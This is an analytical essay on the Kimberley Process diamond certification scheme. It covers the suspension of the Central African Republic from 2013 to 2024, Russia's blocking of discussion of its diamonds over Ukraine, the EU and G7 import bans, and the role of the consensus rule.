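The rebel coalition Séléka took the capital, Bangui, on 24 March 2013, and its leader, Michel Djotodia, became president. On 18 April the KP's South African Chair, Welile Nhlapo, called for extra vigilance. He then circulated a proposal to suspend the country's trade, and on 23 May he announced that it had passed by written procedure. His notice, the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (2013), lists 19 participants that supported the suspension, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States, the EU, India and the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). About thirty others, including China and the UAE, are not listed, but silence counts as consent under the procedure.

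Read literally, the definition of conflict diamonds fitted the case better before the coup than after it. François Bozizé, the president whom Séléka overthrew, had himself taken power in 2003 with rebels who exploited diamonds. *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (Beevor, 2024), a study for the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), explains that those stones no longer counted as conflict diamonds once he was president. After the coup, Djotodia could likewise have argued that Séléka was now the government.

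Participants avoided this problem by relying on the KP's rules about controls, which the new government could not enforce. Djotodia had little control over Séléka's militias, and Séléka commanders were moving into the mining areas. One took over a diamond buying house in the south-west, reportedly forced miners to sell to him for far less than the stones were worth, and issued his own mining permits.

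Few participants had anything to lose from the suspension. The Central African Republic exported 371,000 carats in 2012, worth $62.1 million, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels*. These stones made up about half of the country's exports, but well under 1 per cent of the world's diamonds. The new rulers in Bangui had far more at stake, but they did not object, even though the country was still a participant.

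*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 622/2013* (2013) put the suspension into EU law in June by leaving the country off a new list of participants. European customs officers therefore had to treat a suspended participant the same way as one the Kimberley Process had removed.

### Smuggling under the ban

A year later, the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic do not enter the legitimate trade* (2014) acknowledged that mining continued and that Central African stones had turned up in international shipments despite the ban. It asked trading countries to seize such stones and to send photographs of suspicious parcels to the Kimberley Process' diamond experts, who would compare them with the Central African "footprint", the mix of sizes, colours and clarity typical of that country's diamonds.

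The UN Panel of Experts (2014), which investigates breaches of the UN's sanctions on the country, estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats of diamonds, worth $24 million, since the suspension. Legal exporters had shipped that many carats in less than five months of 2012. If the estimate is about right, the trade as a whole had shrunk considerably. But the war had also driven diggers and buyers away from the diamond fields, so the suspension probably caused only part of the fall.

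The best-documented case began in May 2014, when Belgian authorities seized 6,634 carats of diamonds sent to Kardiam, the Antwerp branch of the Central African buying house Badica. The stones had travelled through Kinshasa and Dubai with a KP certificate that gave the DRC as their origin. Investigators believed that some came from rebel-held mines in the east of the Central African Republic. The UN sanctioned both companies from August 2015 until 2021.

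Former members of the UN panel told Beevor that other companies had also bought from armed groups, but that only the evidence against Badica was strong enough for sanctions. The sanctions changed how the company behaved, and it agreed to check its suppliers more carefully. The KP could not have sanctioned Badica itself, because it can suspend a country but not punish a dealer.

### Eight zones in the south-west

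In July 2015 participants amended the suspension to allow exports from "compliant zones" (the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015)). A zone was a sub-prefecture, a local administrative district. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*, by a Belgian research institute that belongs to the KP's civil society coalition, lists the four tests it had to pass:

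- The government controlled the area.
- Rebels did not interfere there.
- People could move around safely.
- Officials could monitor production and trace the stones.

The KP had restricted only one field in Zimbabwe, but it barred exports from the whole of the Central African Republic except for sub-prefectures that had been approved. Eight were approved, all in the south-west, including the diamond towns of Berberati and Carnot. Beevor dates the first five approvals to July 2015 and the other three to September 2016, while IPIS places all eight between 2016 and 2019. The later start is more likely, since the 2015 decision only set the conditions, and legal exports resumed in 2016.

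A buyer in one of these zones had officials at the sub-prefecture's office seal his stones in a bag, then sent them to Bangui. Until 2019 a KP monitoring team had to inspect each parcel before it could leave the country, which could take one to three months. Meanwhile the buyer's money was tied up, so he had good reason to send only some of his stones through the legal channel. A former UN expert told Beevor that most illicit sellers took 10 to 20 per cent of their diamonds to the official export office and the rest over the border.

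Traders and the government complained, and in 2019 participants moved the inspection to after export. The monitoring team now judged from photographs and paperwork whether a parcel's footprint matched the south-west. One of its civil society experts told Beevor that the photographs were often too poor to use and arrived months late. The expert also suspected that smugglers had learned what a south-western parcel should look like. Before the change, a parcel stayed in Bangui if the team had doubts, but now its stones had usually been sold on before the team saw a picture.

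The official figures below come from Beevor for 2012 and 2016, and from the UN's *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025) for the later years.

| Year | Legal exports (carats) | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | No special restrictions |
| 2016 | 10,653 | Approved zones only, inspection before export |
| 2020 | 50,410 | Approved zones only, inspection after export |
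| 2022 | 115,607 | The same |
| 2024, to mid-December | 112,807 | The same until 15 November, then no zone restrictions |

The quicker procedure probably helped exports grow, although the pandemic makes 2020 a poor baseline. Even at their peak in 2022, legal exports were less than a third of their pre-war level.

### Why the other fields stayed closed

No zone gained approval after 2019, partly because armed groups still held much of the north-east and raided mining areas elsewhere. The other reason was Wagner, a Russian mercenary company whose instructors arrived after talks between the Russian and Central African governments in October 2017. When rebels attacked Bangui in January 2021, Wagner helped the army, Rwandan troops and UN peacekeepers drive them back. The government then regained most of the larger towns.

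This should have made more districts eligible, since two of the four tests were about keeping rebels out. But Wagner was also going into business. Investigators linked it to a diamond trading company called Diamville, and GI-TOC reported that Wagner's men threatened state agents and blocked official inspections at Ndassima, a gold mine. If the same happens at a diamond mine, officials cannot monitor production there, even if no rebels are nearby.

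Wagner fought for the government, so its diamonds were not conflict diamonds under the KP's definition. They still worried Western governments, and the US and EU programmes that had helped the country improve its controls stalled. When Russia chaired the KP in 2020 and 2021, it put fully lifting the suspension on the agenda, without success. According to Beevor, the consensus rule was an important factor in blocking a proposal for more zones.

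The partial ban satisfied almost nobody. The monitoring team's expert told Beevor it was a political compromise that still restricted eastern diamonds in some ways but could not reliably keep them out of the legal trade.

### Miners, smugglers and armed groups

The fullest study of the embargo's effects is IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, published in June 2025. IPIS interviewed miners, traders, officials, campaigners and international experts, and concluded that the embargo often harmed artisanal miners, who dig by hand, more than armed groups. Both legal and illegal buyers paid miners less because of the risk of handling Central African stones. From 2016, low prices and a worsening economy drove a growing number of miners to switch to gold, which the KP does not cover.

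Interviews are a good way to learn why miners changed their work, but they cannot measure how much of the damage came from the embargo rather than the war. For example, militias had driven many Muslim diamond buyers into Cameroon, and those buyers would have been missing even if exports had stayed legal. Still, Beevor's separate study, based on 14 interviews and earlier research, reached similar conclusions and explains how the ban could cause such damage.

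Diamond diggers can work for months without finding a stone, so somebody has to pay for their food and tools. Before 2013, a buying house such as Badica often paid, expecting to sell the stones abroad. When legal demand collapsed, buying houses had less money to advance. Smugglers sometimes offered miners a better price for a stone, but they did not fund the weeks of digging before it was found. Gold suited miners better because they could follow a seam and spend what they found in the local shop. According to one mining expert, the country produced five times as much gold as diamonds by weight in the first quarter of 2023.

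Smugglers gained a larger share of the diamond trade. One expert estimated that they handled 10 to 20 per cent of the stones before 2013. The UN Panel of Experts' 2025 report cited government officials and others who thought that as much as 90 per cent of the country's gold and diamonds left illegally. That figure is hard to believe for diamonds in 2024, because if legal exports of 112,807 carats were only a tenth of production, the country would have mined more than 1.1 million carats that year, over twice its pre-war annual output.

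A share near 90 per cent is more plausible for the early years of the partial reopening. Beevor gives estimates of $183 million to $240 million for the diamonds smuggled out between 2016 and 2020. At $142 a carat, the Kimberley Process's average value for production in 2020, that is about 260,000 to 340,000 carats a year, several times the legal exports.

There is little sign that the ban weakened the armed groups. Groups that controlled mining areas could tax miners and everything they bought, whether or not the diamonds had a certificate. They also made money from gold, cattle and road traffic. A mining expert told Beevor that roadblocks "do not select whether you are carrying gold or diamonds or bananas".

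The groups' income from mines fell after 2021, but the UN panel attributed this to military operations and the return of state authority. The rebel group 3R, for example, had taxed gold miners at Idéré, near the Cameroonian border, until it lost the site in 2021. Rebels then turned to kidnapping and highway robbery, and some in the east hired out their fighters for the war in Sudan. An army that retakes a mine immediately ends the rebels' income from it, whereas a trade ban can reduce that income only through its effect on the smugglers and dealers between the mine and the buyer.

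The ban may still have prevented something worse, because if exports had stayed legal in 2013, Séléka's commanders could have sold diamonds openly in Antwerp and Dubai, probably at better prices. The interviews cannot rule this out. In *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, Borsky and Leiter (2022) found that the KP makes armed conflict a greater obstacle to a country's diamond trade. This suggests that legal buyers stay away, though trade statistics don't show how many of the missing stones were smuggled out instead.

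### How participants lifted the ban

The deadlock ended in 2024, when the UAE held the chair. The KP had announced a review mission in 2019 but postponed it for security reasons. In February 2024, Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who had brought Venezuela back into the KP in 2016, visited the Central African Republic on his own initiative to show that an inspection was feasible. At a special Plenary in Dubai in May, participants set a date for the review mission, according to Al Bawaba's *UAE Concludes UN-Mandated Kimberley Process Meetings and Historic Special Plenary in Dubai* (2024).

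The mission toured important diamond areas from 9 to 15 September, the first time since 2015 that KP experts had been able to check conditions on the ground. Feriel Zerouki, president of the World Diamond Council, told JCK that the mission found the country met the minimum requirements. The mining minister, Rufin Benam Beltoungou, said that "the security problem no longer arises", according to TRT Afrika's *Central Africa Republic seeks lifting of embargo on its diamonds* (2024).

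That was an exaggeration. The UN peacekeeping mission still described security as volatile, with recurrent clashes over access to mining sites. The International Crisis Group had reported in October that rebels were fighting the government in many rural areas, particularly around gold and diamond mines. Participants could have approved the safer districts and left the others closed, as the zone system allowed.

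Instead, on 15 November the Plenary lifted every restriction. The decision was unanimous, according to Financial Afrik's *Centrafrique reprise des exportations des diamants bruts* (2024). The only condition IPIS mentions is that the country report on its progress at the KP's two meetings in 2025. In the same week, the Security Council extended the peacekeepers' mandate because armed groups were still a threat.

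IPIS objected that the debate had been largely political, with little attention to UN and NGO reports on the mining areas. The Chair, Bin Sulayem, also had an interest in the outcome because he ran Dubai's commodities free zone, and most of the Central African Republic's legal diamonds had gone through Dubai in recent years. He may still have been right to press for the mission, which others had put off for five years, but the governments judging its findings had their own reasons to want a particular answer.

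Even the critics hardly defended the embargo. Jaff Bamenjo, speaking for the civil society coalition, called lifting it "the right decision" in a statement published by the Kimberley Process (2024). Hans Merket of IPIS told JCK that the embargo had largely fuelled smuggling. They wanted the KP to act against corruption and smuggling and support miners after lifting the embargo, but participants adopted no such plan.

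### Since the lifting

So far, official figures do not show the sharp rise in legal exports that IPIS had expected, which could have made smuggled stones easier to hide. The Kimberley Process' *Central African Republic* page gives production of about 113,000 carats for 2025, close to the legal exports of 2024 and about a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. Either the eastern mines are producing little or their diamonds still leave illegally. The same page still lists only the eight south-western sub-prefectures as approved to export, so an importer who relied on it could think the old restrictions applied.

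In January 2025, weeks after the ban ended, the authorities displayed a rough diamond of 177 carats, among the largest ever found in the country. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) reports that a licensed South African trader had agreed to buy it for $5 million, but the sale was cancelled in February after Wagner's local leader intervened. The diamond then disappeared, and the paper's sources found no record of a legal export.

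Security has improved in some respects. In December 2024 a rebel coalition claimed an attack on the army near the Chadian border, but its leading group, the UPC, made a deal with the government the following April, as did 3R. Both groups formally disarmed and disbanded in July 2025 (International Relations Review, *The Central African Republic*, 2025). Organised crime remains a serious concern. *Malicious markets* (Dukhan and De Koning, GI-TOC, June 2026) maps a "violent criminal ecosystem" in the country.

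### Did certification reduce conflict elsewhere?

One country's experience cannot show whether the KP as a whole made wars less likely. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) tested this in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and for each year from 1997 to 2013 counted the squares that had at least one battle.

They needed to know where people could dig for river diamonds, but a map of actual mines would have been misleading because war itself opens and closes mines. They used geology instead, and counted a square as a diamond square if it contained a stretch of river downstream of the kind of volcanic rock that can hold diamonds. There were 689 of these. The researchers then compared how the frequency of battles changed in diamond squares and in all the others, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified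 form, their model is:

Battle = β × (diamond square × period) + square effect + year effect + error

The square effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as terrain, and the year effect accounts for changes across the whole continent. After these adjustments, β measures the extra change in diamond squares compared with 2001, the last year before governments began to introduce the scheme.

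Between 2002 and 2005, the chance of a battle in a diamond square fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to other squares. Before the KP, about 8.7 per cent of diamond squares saw a battle in an average year, so this was a fall of more than half. The gap widened to between 6.5 and 7.2 points in later years, partly because fighting increased elsewhere.

When Binzel and colleagues left out Angola and Sierra Leone, whose wars ended in 2002, the estimate for 2002 to 2005 dropped by about half and was only weakly significant. The estimates for the later periods were firmer, at 4.0 and 4.5 points. This test still included the DRC, whose main war formally ended in 2003. A stricter comparison, between diamond squares and other squares in the same country and year, gave estimates of 4.5 points for 2002 to 2005 and 3.7 for the next four years. They also checked squares suited to gold digging, which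 the KP should not have affected, and found no similar fall in fighting.

This is good evidence that something made diamond areas more peaceful. The KP is a plausible cause, though the peace deals of those years may have mattered more. Earlier research is mixed. Heffernan (2016) found that the KP reduced conflict, while Berman and colleagues (2017) found no substantial effect, though they studied industrial mines.

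The data cover only battles between armed groups, so they would exclude soldiers shooting unarmed miners at Marange. They end in 2013, the year the Central African Republic lost its legal market, and they measure the effect of introducing certificates across a continent rather than withdrawing them from one country. Introducing certificates may well have worked better. In 2003 nearly all the major producers and buyers adopted the same rules together, and rebels had fewer places to sell uncertified stones. Ten years later, a Central African smuggler could cross into a neighbouring country still in the scheme and try to get a certificate there.

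## What happens when the offender is too large to suspend?

Russia mines about 30 per cent of the world's rough diamonds. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it has used the consensus rule to keep the KP from even discussing whether diamond sales help pay for the war. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, and the EU instead banned Russian diamonds under their own laws from January 2024. The bans have probably made larger Russian stones harder to sell in the West, but Russian mines appear to have kept their share of world output.

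### Six sponsors and five objectors

Alrosa, a company 33 per cent owned by the Russian state, produced about 30 per cent of the world's diamonds in 2021, according to the Cyprus Mail's *When you buy diamonds think of Bucha, Ukraine envoy says* (2022). Ukraine's ambassador to South Africa, Liubov Abravitova, argued that people who bought Russian stones were "basically sponsoring the killings".

In the spring of 2022 Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States asked participants to discuss Russia's invasion at the June Intersessional in Botswana. They also wanted to consider extending the definition of conflict diamonds to state actors. BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022) quotes several of the letters that followed, which Reuters obtained. A draft agenda dated 20 May set aside an hour for the subject. Russia's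 delegate replied in a letter of the same date that the situation in Ukraine had "no implications" for the KP and was "absolutely beyond the scope" of the scheme. Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali also objected, and the item came off the agenda. Jacob Thamage of Botswana, the KP's Chair, later told Reuters that participants had adopted an agenda only after a long debate, SABC News reported.

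All four of Russia's supporters had sided with it in recent UN votes. Mali, like the Central African Republic, relied on Russian military contractors. But Russia did not need their help, since its own objection was enough to block consensus.

Russia was right about the definition, which covers rebels and their allies. A lawyer might have stretched it to cover Russia, which had been the ally of separatist rebels in eastern Ukraine since 2014. Ukraine instead asked participants to change the wording, which suggests that its government saw little hope in the existing text. Participants had cited weak controls against the Republic of Congo and Zimbabwe, but that argument didn't fit Ukraine's complaint about how Russia spent its diamond money, because Russia's certificates could be accurate however the money was spent.

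Canada's delegate, Ioanna Sahas Martin, made a better case for at least holding the discussion. She wrote that the Kimberley Process could not credibly guarantee diamonds as conflict-free while refusing to consider whether Russia's exports were financing an invasion. A discussion would not have committed anyone to a sanction, because Russia could still have vetoed one.

Ukraine's representative, Andrii Tkalenko, proposed going much further. His second amendment would have let participants expel a country by majority vote if it infringed another participant's sovereignty. Britain, the EU and the United States also said that Russia should give up the KP committees it chaired. Russia's finance ministry condemned all this as an attempt by campaigners and an "absolute minority" of Western participants to "politicize" the KP, according to Engineering News' *Russia hits back at attempts to 'politicise'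 its diamonds*. The sponsors were only six of some 60 participants, though one was the EU, with its 27 member states.

A far smaller producer could have blocked the agenda item just as easily, so Russia's size does not explain the deadlock inside the KP. Size would have mattered if Russia had lost its veto, because suspension would have required every participant to stop buying nearly a third of the world's rough diamonds. India's cutting industry would have borne much of the loss. Reuters did not name India, China or the UAE among the objectors, but they had no need to object because Russia already had.

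### Meetings without a record

By the November 2023 Plenary in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, delegates were arguing about whether the final communiqué could mention Ukraine's request. The meeting ran more than twelve hours over time, according to Jeweller Magazine's *Conflict diamonds*. Michel Yoboué, who led the civil society coalition, complained that the Plenary could not "even note the simple fact" that Ukraine had sent it a letter, and the coalition walked out. According to the US State Department's *Zimbabwe*, the KP did not issue a communiqué because Russia refused to support one that acknowledged the request.

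The dispute mattered in practice because plenary communiqués had set out the terms for Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire. Without one, outsiders have to piece together what participants decided from the statements of governments that disagree.

A year later in Dubai, Russia blocked the discussion again. In its *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024), the British foreign ministry (FCDO) accused Russia of having "abused the rules around consensus", though those rules entitled Russia to object. In November 2025 the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) again regretted that participants could not discuss Russia's diamonds.

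Participants other than Russia also blocked a wider definition. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) reported that vetoes had come "from all sides" that week. The participants had nearly agreed on the phrase "systematic or widespread violence", but many wanted to exempt violence by governments. The coalition also pointed out that a better definition would not be enough, because somebody would still veto any finding that a particular country's stones were conflict diamonds.

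IDEX Online reported that the December 2026 Plenary in New Delhi settled some administrative business but again ended without a communiqué. In its closing assessment on 4 December, the civil society coalition said participants "remain unable to agree on whether to even acknowledge concerns" about how diamonds help finance Russia's war.

### Bans outside the KP

The United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on Alrosa by June 2022. The EU banned lab-grown diamonds from Russia that October but did not ban natural ones until 18 December 2023, almost 22 months after the invasion.

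Belgium's position probably explains part of the delay. The European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) estimates that diamonds earned Russia €4 billion a year, of which about €1.5 billion came from sales to the EU. Belgium handles 99.99 per cent of the EU's rough diamond imports. If Belgium alone had stopped buying Russian diamonds, Antwerp's dealers could have lost the business to Dubai or India, with little loss to Russia. EU sanctions also need the agreement of every member state, so Belgium had a veto of its own. The Commission thought a ban would work only if most of the world's retail market joined in. The G7 leaders agreed to a joint ban on 6 December 2023.

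The EU then tightened its rules in stages:

| From | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Ban on non-industrial diamonds that originate in Russia, come from there or have passed through it |
| 1 March 2024 | Ban extended to Russian natural stones of 1 carat or more that somebody has cut in another country |
| 1 September 2024 | Minimum weight lowered to half a carat, and lab-grown stones included |
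| 1 March 2025 | KP certificates for imported rough must name every country where the stones were mined |
| 24 April 2026 | Importers of polished stones must sign a statement that the stones are not Russian |

The extension of March 2024 was essential because most of the world's diamonds are cut in India, and customs officers normally treat a stone cut there as an Indian product, since cutting transforms it. The EU and its partners therefore had to ask where a stone was mined, which an ordinary customs declaration doesn't show.

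The minimum weight leaves a gap, because it applies to the stone as it arrives. Cutting often removes half of a diamond's weight or more, so a 0.9-carat Russian rough stone could be cut in Surat into a 0.4-carat polished stone that an importer can legally bring into the EU. Jewellery is another gap, because a Russian diamond that customs should refuse as a loose stone may be legal in a ring. The EU had planned to ban jewellery made in third countries with Russian stones from September 2024, but it postponed the ban in June 2024 and had not set a new date by December 2025.

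### Checking stones in Antwerp

Rough diamonds of half a carat or more can enter the EU only after a check at the Diamond Office in Antwerp. The importer brings the KP certificate and commercial papers, and officials examine the documents and the stones. If they are satisfied, they record the parcel in a registry and issue a G7 certificate, a 35-digit number on the import declaration. The stones can then leave the EU and return without repeating this check.

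The system relies on the KP's paperwork but is stricter than the KP. For larger stones, the EU now refuses mixed-parcel certificates that leave out the countries of origin, with an exception for old stock. A Dubai dealer who wants to sell a mixed parcel in Antwerp therefore has to find out where its stones came from, or at least list some countries on the certificate. By changing its own import rules, the EU obtained more information than KP participants had been willing to require of one another.

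Polished diamonds proved much harder. The EU first intended to make tracing and certification compulsory in September 2024, then in March 2025, then in January 2026. When it announced the last delay, the Council cited unresolved questions about who would govern the system and concern about the "level playing field" among G7 members, according to Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs*. If Belgium demanded digital records while New York accepted an invoice, traders would have a reason to avoid Belgium.

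The January 2026 deadline did not hold either. In December 2025 the Commission admitted that countries still applied different standards of evidence and said it would keep accepting documents. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) then made the signed statement compulsory from 24 April, although Antwerp's trade body, AWDC, had already told importers to supply it from January. AWDC's *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) describes the importer's duty as one of "best effort" and notes that digital tracing is not mandatory. An importer who checks the papers properly therefore complies with the guidelines even if deceived.

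The United States still bans Russian diamonds of half a carat and above, but it relies even more on importers, whose own certification it generally accepts, according to JCK. The Treasury also exempts stones that left Russia before the ban on their size took effect. On 26 August 2026 it gave that exemption a second one-year extension, until September 2027.

Jeffay (2026), in *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*, puts the exempt stones at well below 5 per cent of annual world supply and presents the extension as a practical step, not a softening of policy. Many of the stones belong to Indian polishers and American importers who bought them legally. But the exemption also covers stones whose origin nobody can determine, so a dishonest dealer could try to pass off a newly mined Russian diamond as old stock. Such claims become less plausible the longer the exemption lasts, so customs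 officers should check them more closely over time.

### Two standards for the same diamond

A valid KP certificate can now get a parcel of Russian rough diamonds into India or the UAE, but officials in Antwerp would refuse the parcel because the certificate shows that the diamonds are Russian.

The KP's rules allow governments to refuse Russia's diamonds, because they do not require participants to buy from one another. But the WTO waiver does not cover bans on a fellow participant, so these governments need another justification under world trade law, most likely the essential security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

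When a club cannot decide, members who control enough of the market can enforce a rule themselves. The G7 countries have a great deal of buying power, but it is hard to use because diamonds often reach them late in the supply chain. A rough diamond leaves Russia with a certificate that names Russia as its origin. If participants had removed Russia from the KP, customs officers in Mumbai and Dubai could have used that certificate to turn its diamonds away. By the time a stone reaches customs in a G7 country, dealers have often mixed it with others and a polisher has cut it, so only the sellers' records connect it to a mine. Much of the expense and delay of the Western bans comes from trying to recover information that Indian customs officers had when the rough diamonds arrived.

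Indian polishers can still choose to cooperate. Those who want to sell to American and European jewellers have a reason to keep Russian stones separate and to keep good records. But polishers will tend to sell Russian stones in whichever markets accept them, so an Indian firm could comply fully with the Western rules without India importing any fewer Russian diamonds.

The bans also burden countries that had no part in the invasion. African producers had no vote on the rules because none belongs to the G7 or the EU, yet their exporters must prove that their stones are not Russian. Having to go through Antwerp changed little for rough diamonds sold to the EU, since nearly all of them already did. The paperwork is a heavier burden, and it is harder for some exporters than for others. A large mine in Botswana can document its output from records it already keeps. A dealer in Sierra Leone who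 buys from hundreds of diggers will find this harder, so a cautious importer may prefer the Botswanan stones.

African producers could also gain from the bans, because Russian competitors have lost legal access to some of their best customers. In a strong market, this might raise the price of stones with a clear African origin. But demand has been weak and stocks high, and in December 2026 the civil society coalition described producing countries and mining communities as struggling with falling prices. Any premium for African stones was evidently too small to offset the fall.

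### Did the bans work?

Russia's share of diamond production has not fallen noticeably. Alrosa alone accounted for about 30 per cent of world output in 2021. The EU's diplomatic service put Russia's share at around a third in November 2025, and Jeffay put it at roughly 30 per cent by volume in August 2026. These are round numbers, and the later ones may partly repeat older estimates, but a collapse in Russian mining would have been hard to miss. The figures measure output rather than sales, and a mining company can store what it cannot sell, so its income could fall for years before its production did.

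India's imports suggest that many of the stones found buyers. The 106 million carats that IANS reported for 2025 nearly match annual world production of roughly 110 million. If Russia produced 30 per cent of that, all other countries produced about 77 million carats, some 29 million less than India imported. Some of the difference may have come from old stocks, and Indian statisticians may have counted some stones twice if traders sent them abroad and brought them back. But a good part of it probably came from Russia. India is not bound by the G7's decisions, and its cutters need the supply.

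Whether Alrosa got a worse price is a separate and probably more important question. Losing the Western market should have forced it to offer discounts, particularly on larger stones. But natural diamond prices were falling anyway, so a drop in Alrosa's revenue would not prove that the bans caused it. A fairer test would compare the prices of Russian stones with those of similar African stones before and after each stage of the bans.

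Sanctions on other goods give a reason for doubt. The EU regulation that introduced the statement for polished diamonds also dealt with machine tools and electronics that Russia uses in the war. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan imported almost 800 per cent more of these goods from the EU than before the invasion, and exported 1,200 per cent more of them to Russia. These goods were entering Russia, whereas diamonds leave it, but the EU has far better records of machine tools than of polished stones. If traders can move machinery through a friendly country on this scale, they should have little trouble moving diamonds.

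Even a fully effective ban could not have done much to stop the war. Russia's diamond revenue was an estimated €4 billion, and the state received only part of it, through taxes and its stake in Alrosa. That is a small sum next to Russia's military spending. The bans make more sense as one of many sanctions, and as a way for Western governments to stop their own shoppers from helping to fund the war.

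### Did they weaken the KP?

The KP was already deadlocked over Russia in June 2022, eighteen months before the G7 agreed on its import ban, so the ban cannot have caused the deadlock. It may have made the deadlock easier for Western governments to tolerate, since they no longer need the KP's permission to refuse Russian diamonds. Yet they kept raising Ukraine at successive Plenaries, which suggests they had not given up on the KP.

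The KP's ordinary work has continued too. Participants lifted the Central African embargo in November 2024, in the same week that Russia blocked discussion of Ukraine. At the 2026 Intersessional in Mumbai, they dealt with a funding problem at the KP's secretariat. The World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, called that meeting "the Kimberley Process at its best" (from *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best*, published by GJEPC, India's gem export council). His praise is unsurprising, since the industry he represents needs the certificate to keep its reputation.

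The civil society coalition was much more critical in 2025, complaining that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that others did not submit annual reports. Those failures have little to do with the bans, and some of the gaps in visits began long before the bans did.

The clearest damage is to the KP certificate, which for twenty years nearly guaranteed that customs officers in any participant country would accept a parcel. In the EU, importers of larger stones now need further proof, and officials refuse some certificates that are valid under the KP's rules. The Commission says its system complements the KP's, and in practice it does, because Antwerp's checks would be much harder without KP certificates. The EU therefore also has a reason to preserve the KP, even with Russia in it.

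## Was the consensus rule to blame, and could it be replaced?

The consensus rule protected Zimbabwe and Russia, but a majority probably would not have voted to suspend either country. For much of 2010 and 2011 the rule worked against Zimbabwe, because it let a few governments hold back diamonds that most participants wanted to release. The rule has been a bigger obstacle to reform than to suspension. Participants have failed for more than a decade to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, and replacing the rule would itself require consensus.

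Many critics blame the rule for much more. Smillie, who helped create the KP, called it "unworkable" in a reply published by JCK, and saw no prospect of serious change while every participant could veto any proposal. In *Rough Business*, an earlier essay for the Institute for Human Rights and Business, he argued that the rule "ensures that nothing will change". Yet the same rule applied to all five countries, so something else must explain why their results were so different.

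### Five countries under one rule

| | Size in the market | Fit with the definition | Allies willing to object | The country's own consent | Default outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, 2004 | Exported 5.2 million carats a year but mined very little | No proven link to rebels | None known | The Chair did not ask for it | No trade, once the Chair had changed the list | Removal until 2007 |
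| Venezuela, 2008 | Less than 0.1% of world output by value | None | Nobody tested this | Yes | No trade, by its own announcement | Self-suspension until 2016 |
| Zimbabwe, 2009–11 | Exported 7.2 million carats in 2011 | None, because soldiers committed the violence | Namibia, South Africa and others | Yes, to the work plan | At first trade, then no exports from Marange | Restrictions on one field for two years |
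| Central African Republic, 2013 | Well under 1% of world output | Arguable, because the rebels had become the government | None | It did not object | At first trade, then no trade | Trade suspension until 2024, with some exports from 2016 |
| Russia, 2022 | About 30% of world output | Weak | Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali | No | Trade | No measure and no discussion |

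The column on consent is the best evidence against the consensus rule, because participants did not reach a consensus to exclude a government that openly resisted in any of the five cases. Venezuela and Zimbabwe agreed to the measures against them, and the Central African Republic did not block its suspension. Only the Republic of Congo was shut out of the trade against its government's wishes, and in that case the Chair had bypassed the participants. Grant (2012), in *The Kimberley Process at ten*, writes that Congo "accepted the suspension", but Congo's officials called the removal arbitrary and complied because they had little choice.

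The narrow definition of conflict diamonds did not always prevent action. According to IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, the KP has officially recognised conflict diamonds in only two situations since 2003, in Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. But participants also put pressure on Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and accepted Congo's removal, because of weak controls. The definition mattered most for Russia, since nobody had a comparable complaint about its controls.

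Ahmed Bin Sulayem, who chaired the KP in 2024 and 2025, nevertheless blames the definition of conflict diamonds alone. In *Indispensable integrity*, he calls the slow pace of consensus "the price of a sovereign buy-in" and says that the KP cannot sanction states because its definition covers only rebels. But the definition has stayed narrow because participants kept vetoing new ones. And as the civil society coalition pointed out in 2025, a participant could still veto the use of a wider definition against a particular country.

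Weak inspection is a separate problem, and a different voting rule would not have solved much of it, because sanctions are unlikely to come to a vote if nobody has investigated the breach. Smillie described a nine-member team in Guinea that spent less than two hours outside the capital and took over a year to finish its report. When a team visited Venezuela in 2008, the government ran the visit, excluded civil society and kept the inspectors away from the mining and trading areas. In 2015 Liberia reported an average value of $458 a carat, more than three times the averages for Botswana, Angola and Canada. Smillie thought this figure alone proved that something was badly wrong, yet nobody questioned it.

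Inspections are still infrequent. IANS reported that the KP's monitoring group completed six review reports in 2026. At that rate, it would need ten years to cover all 60 participants.

Participants have made some improvements in monitoring under the consensus rule. A year after the scheme began, they agreed to inspect one another regularly, which the core document did not require. Russia had treated its diamond production as a state secret, but by 2004 it had agreed to submit figures. Governments could accept both changes because neither threatened a particular country's trade.

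Commercial interest fits the results fairly well. The three countries that mined few diamonds lost all their legal trade for a time, Zimbabwe lost part of it, and Russia lost none within the KP. But five cases are too few to separate the effect of a country's market share from that of its alliances, especially since big producers usually have more allies. Under the consensus rule, Russia would have had a veto however little it mined. Market share affects how many other governments would want to suspend a country if there were no veto, and therefore whether a different rule would change the result.

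### The arithmetic of sixty vetoes

Suppose *n* participants are present and each objects independently with probability *p*. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 60 participants and a 2 per cent chance of an objection from each, this is 0.98^60, or about 30 per cent. Only participants who are present can object, so absences slightly raise the chance of consensus. With 51 in the room, as in New Delhi in 2026, it rises to 36 per cent.

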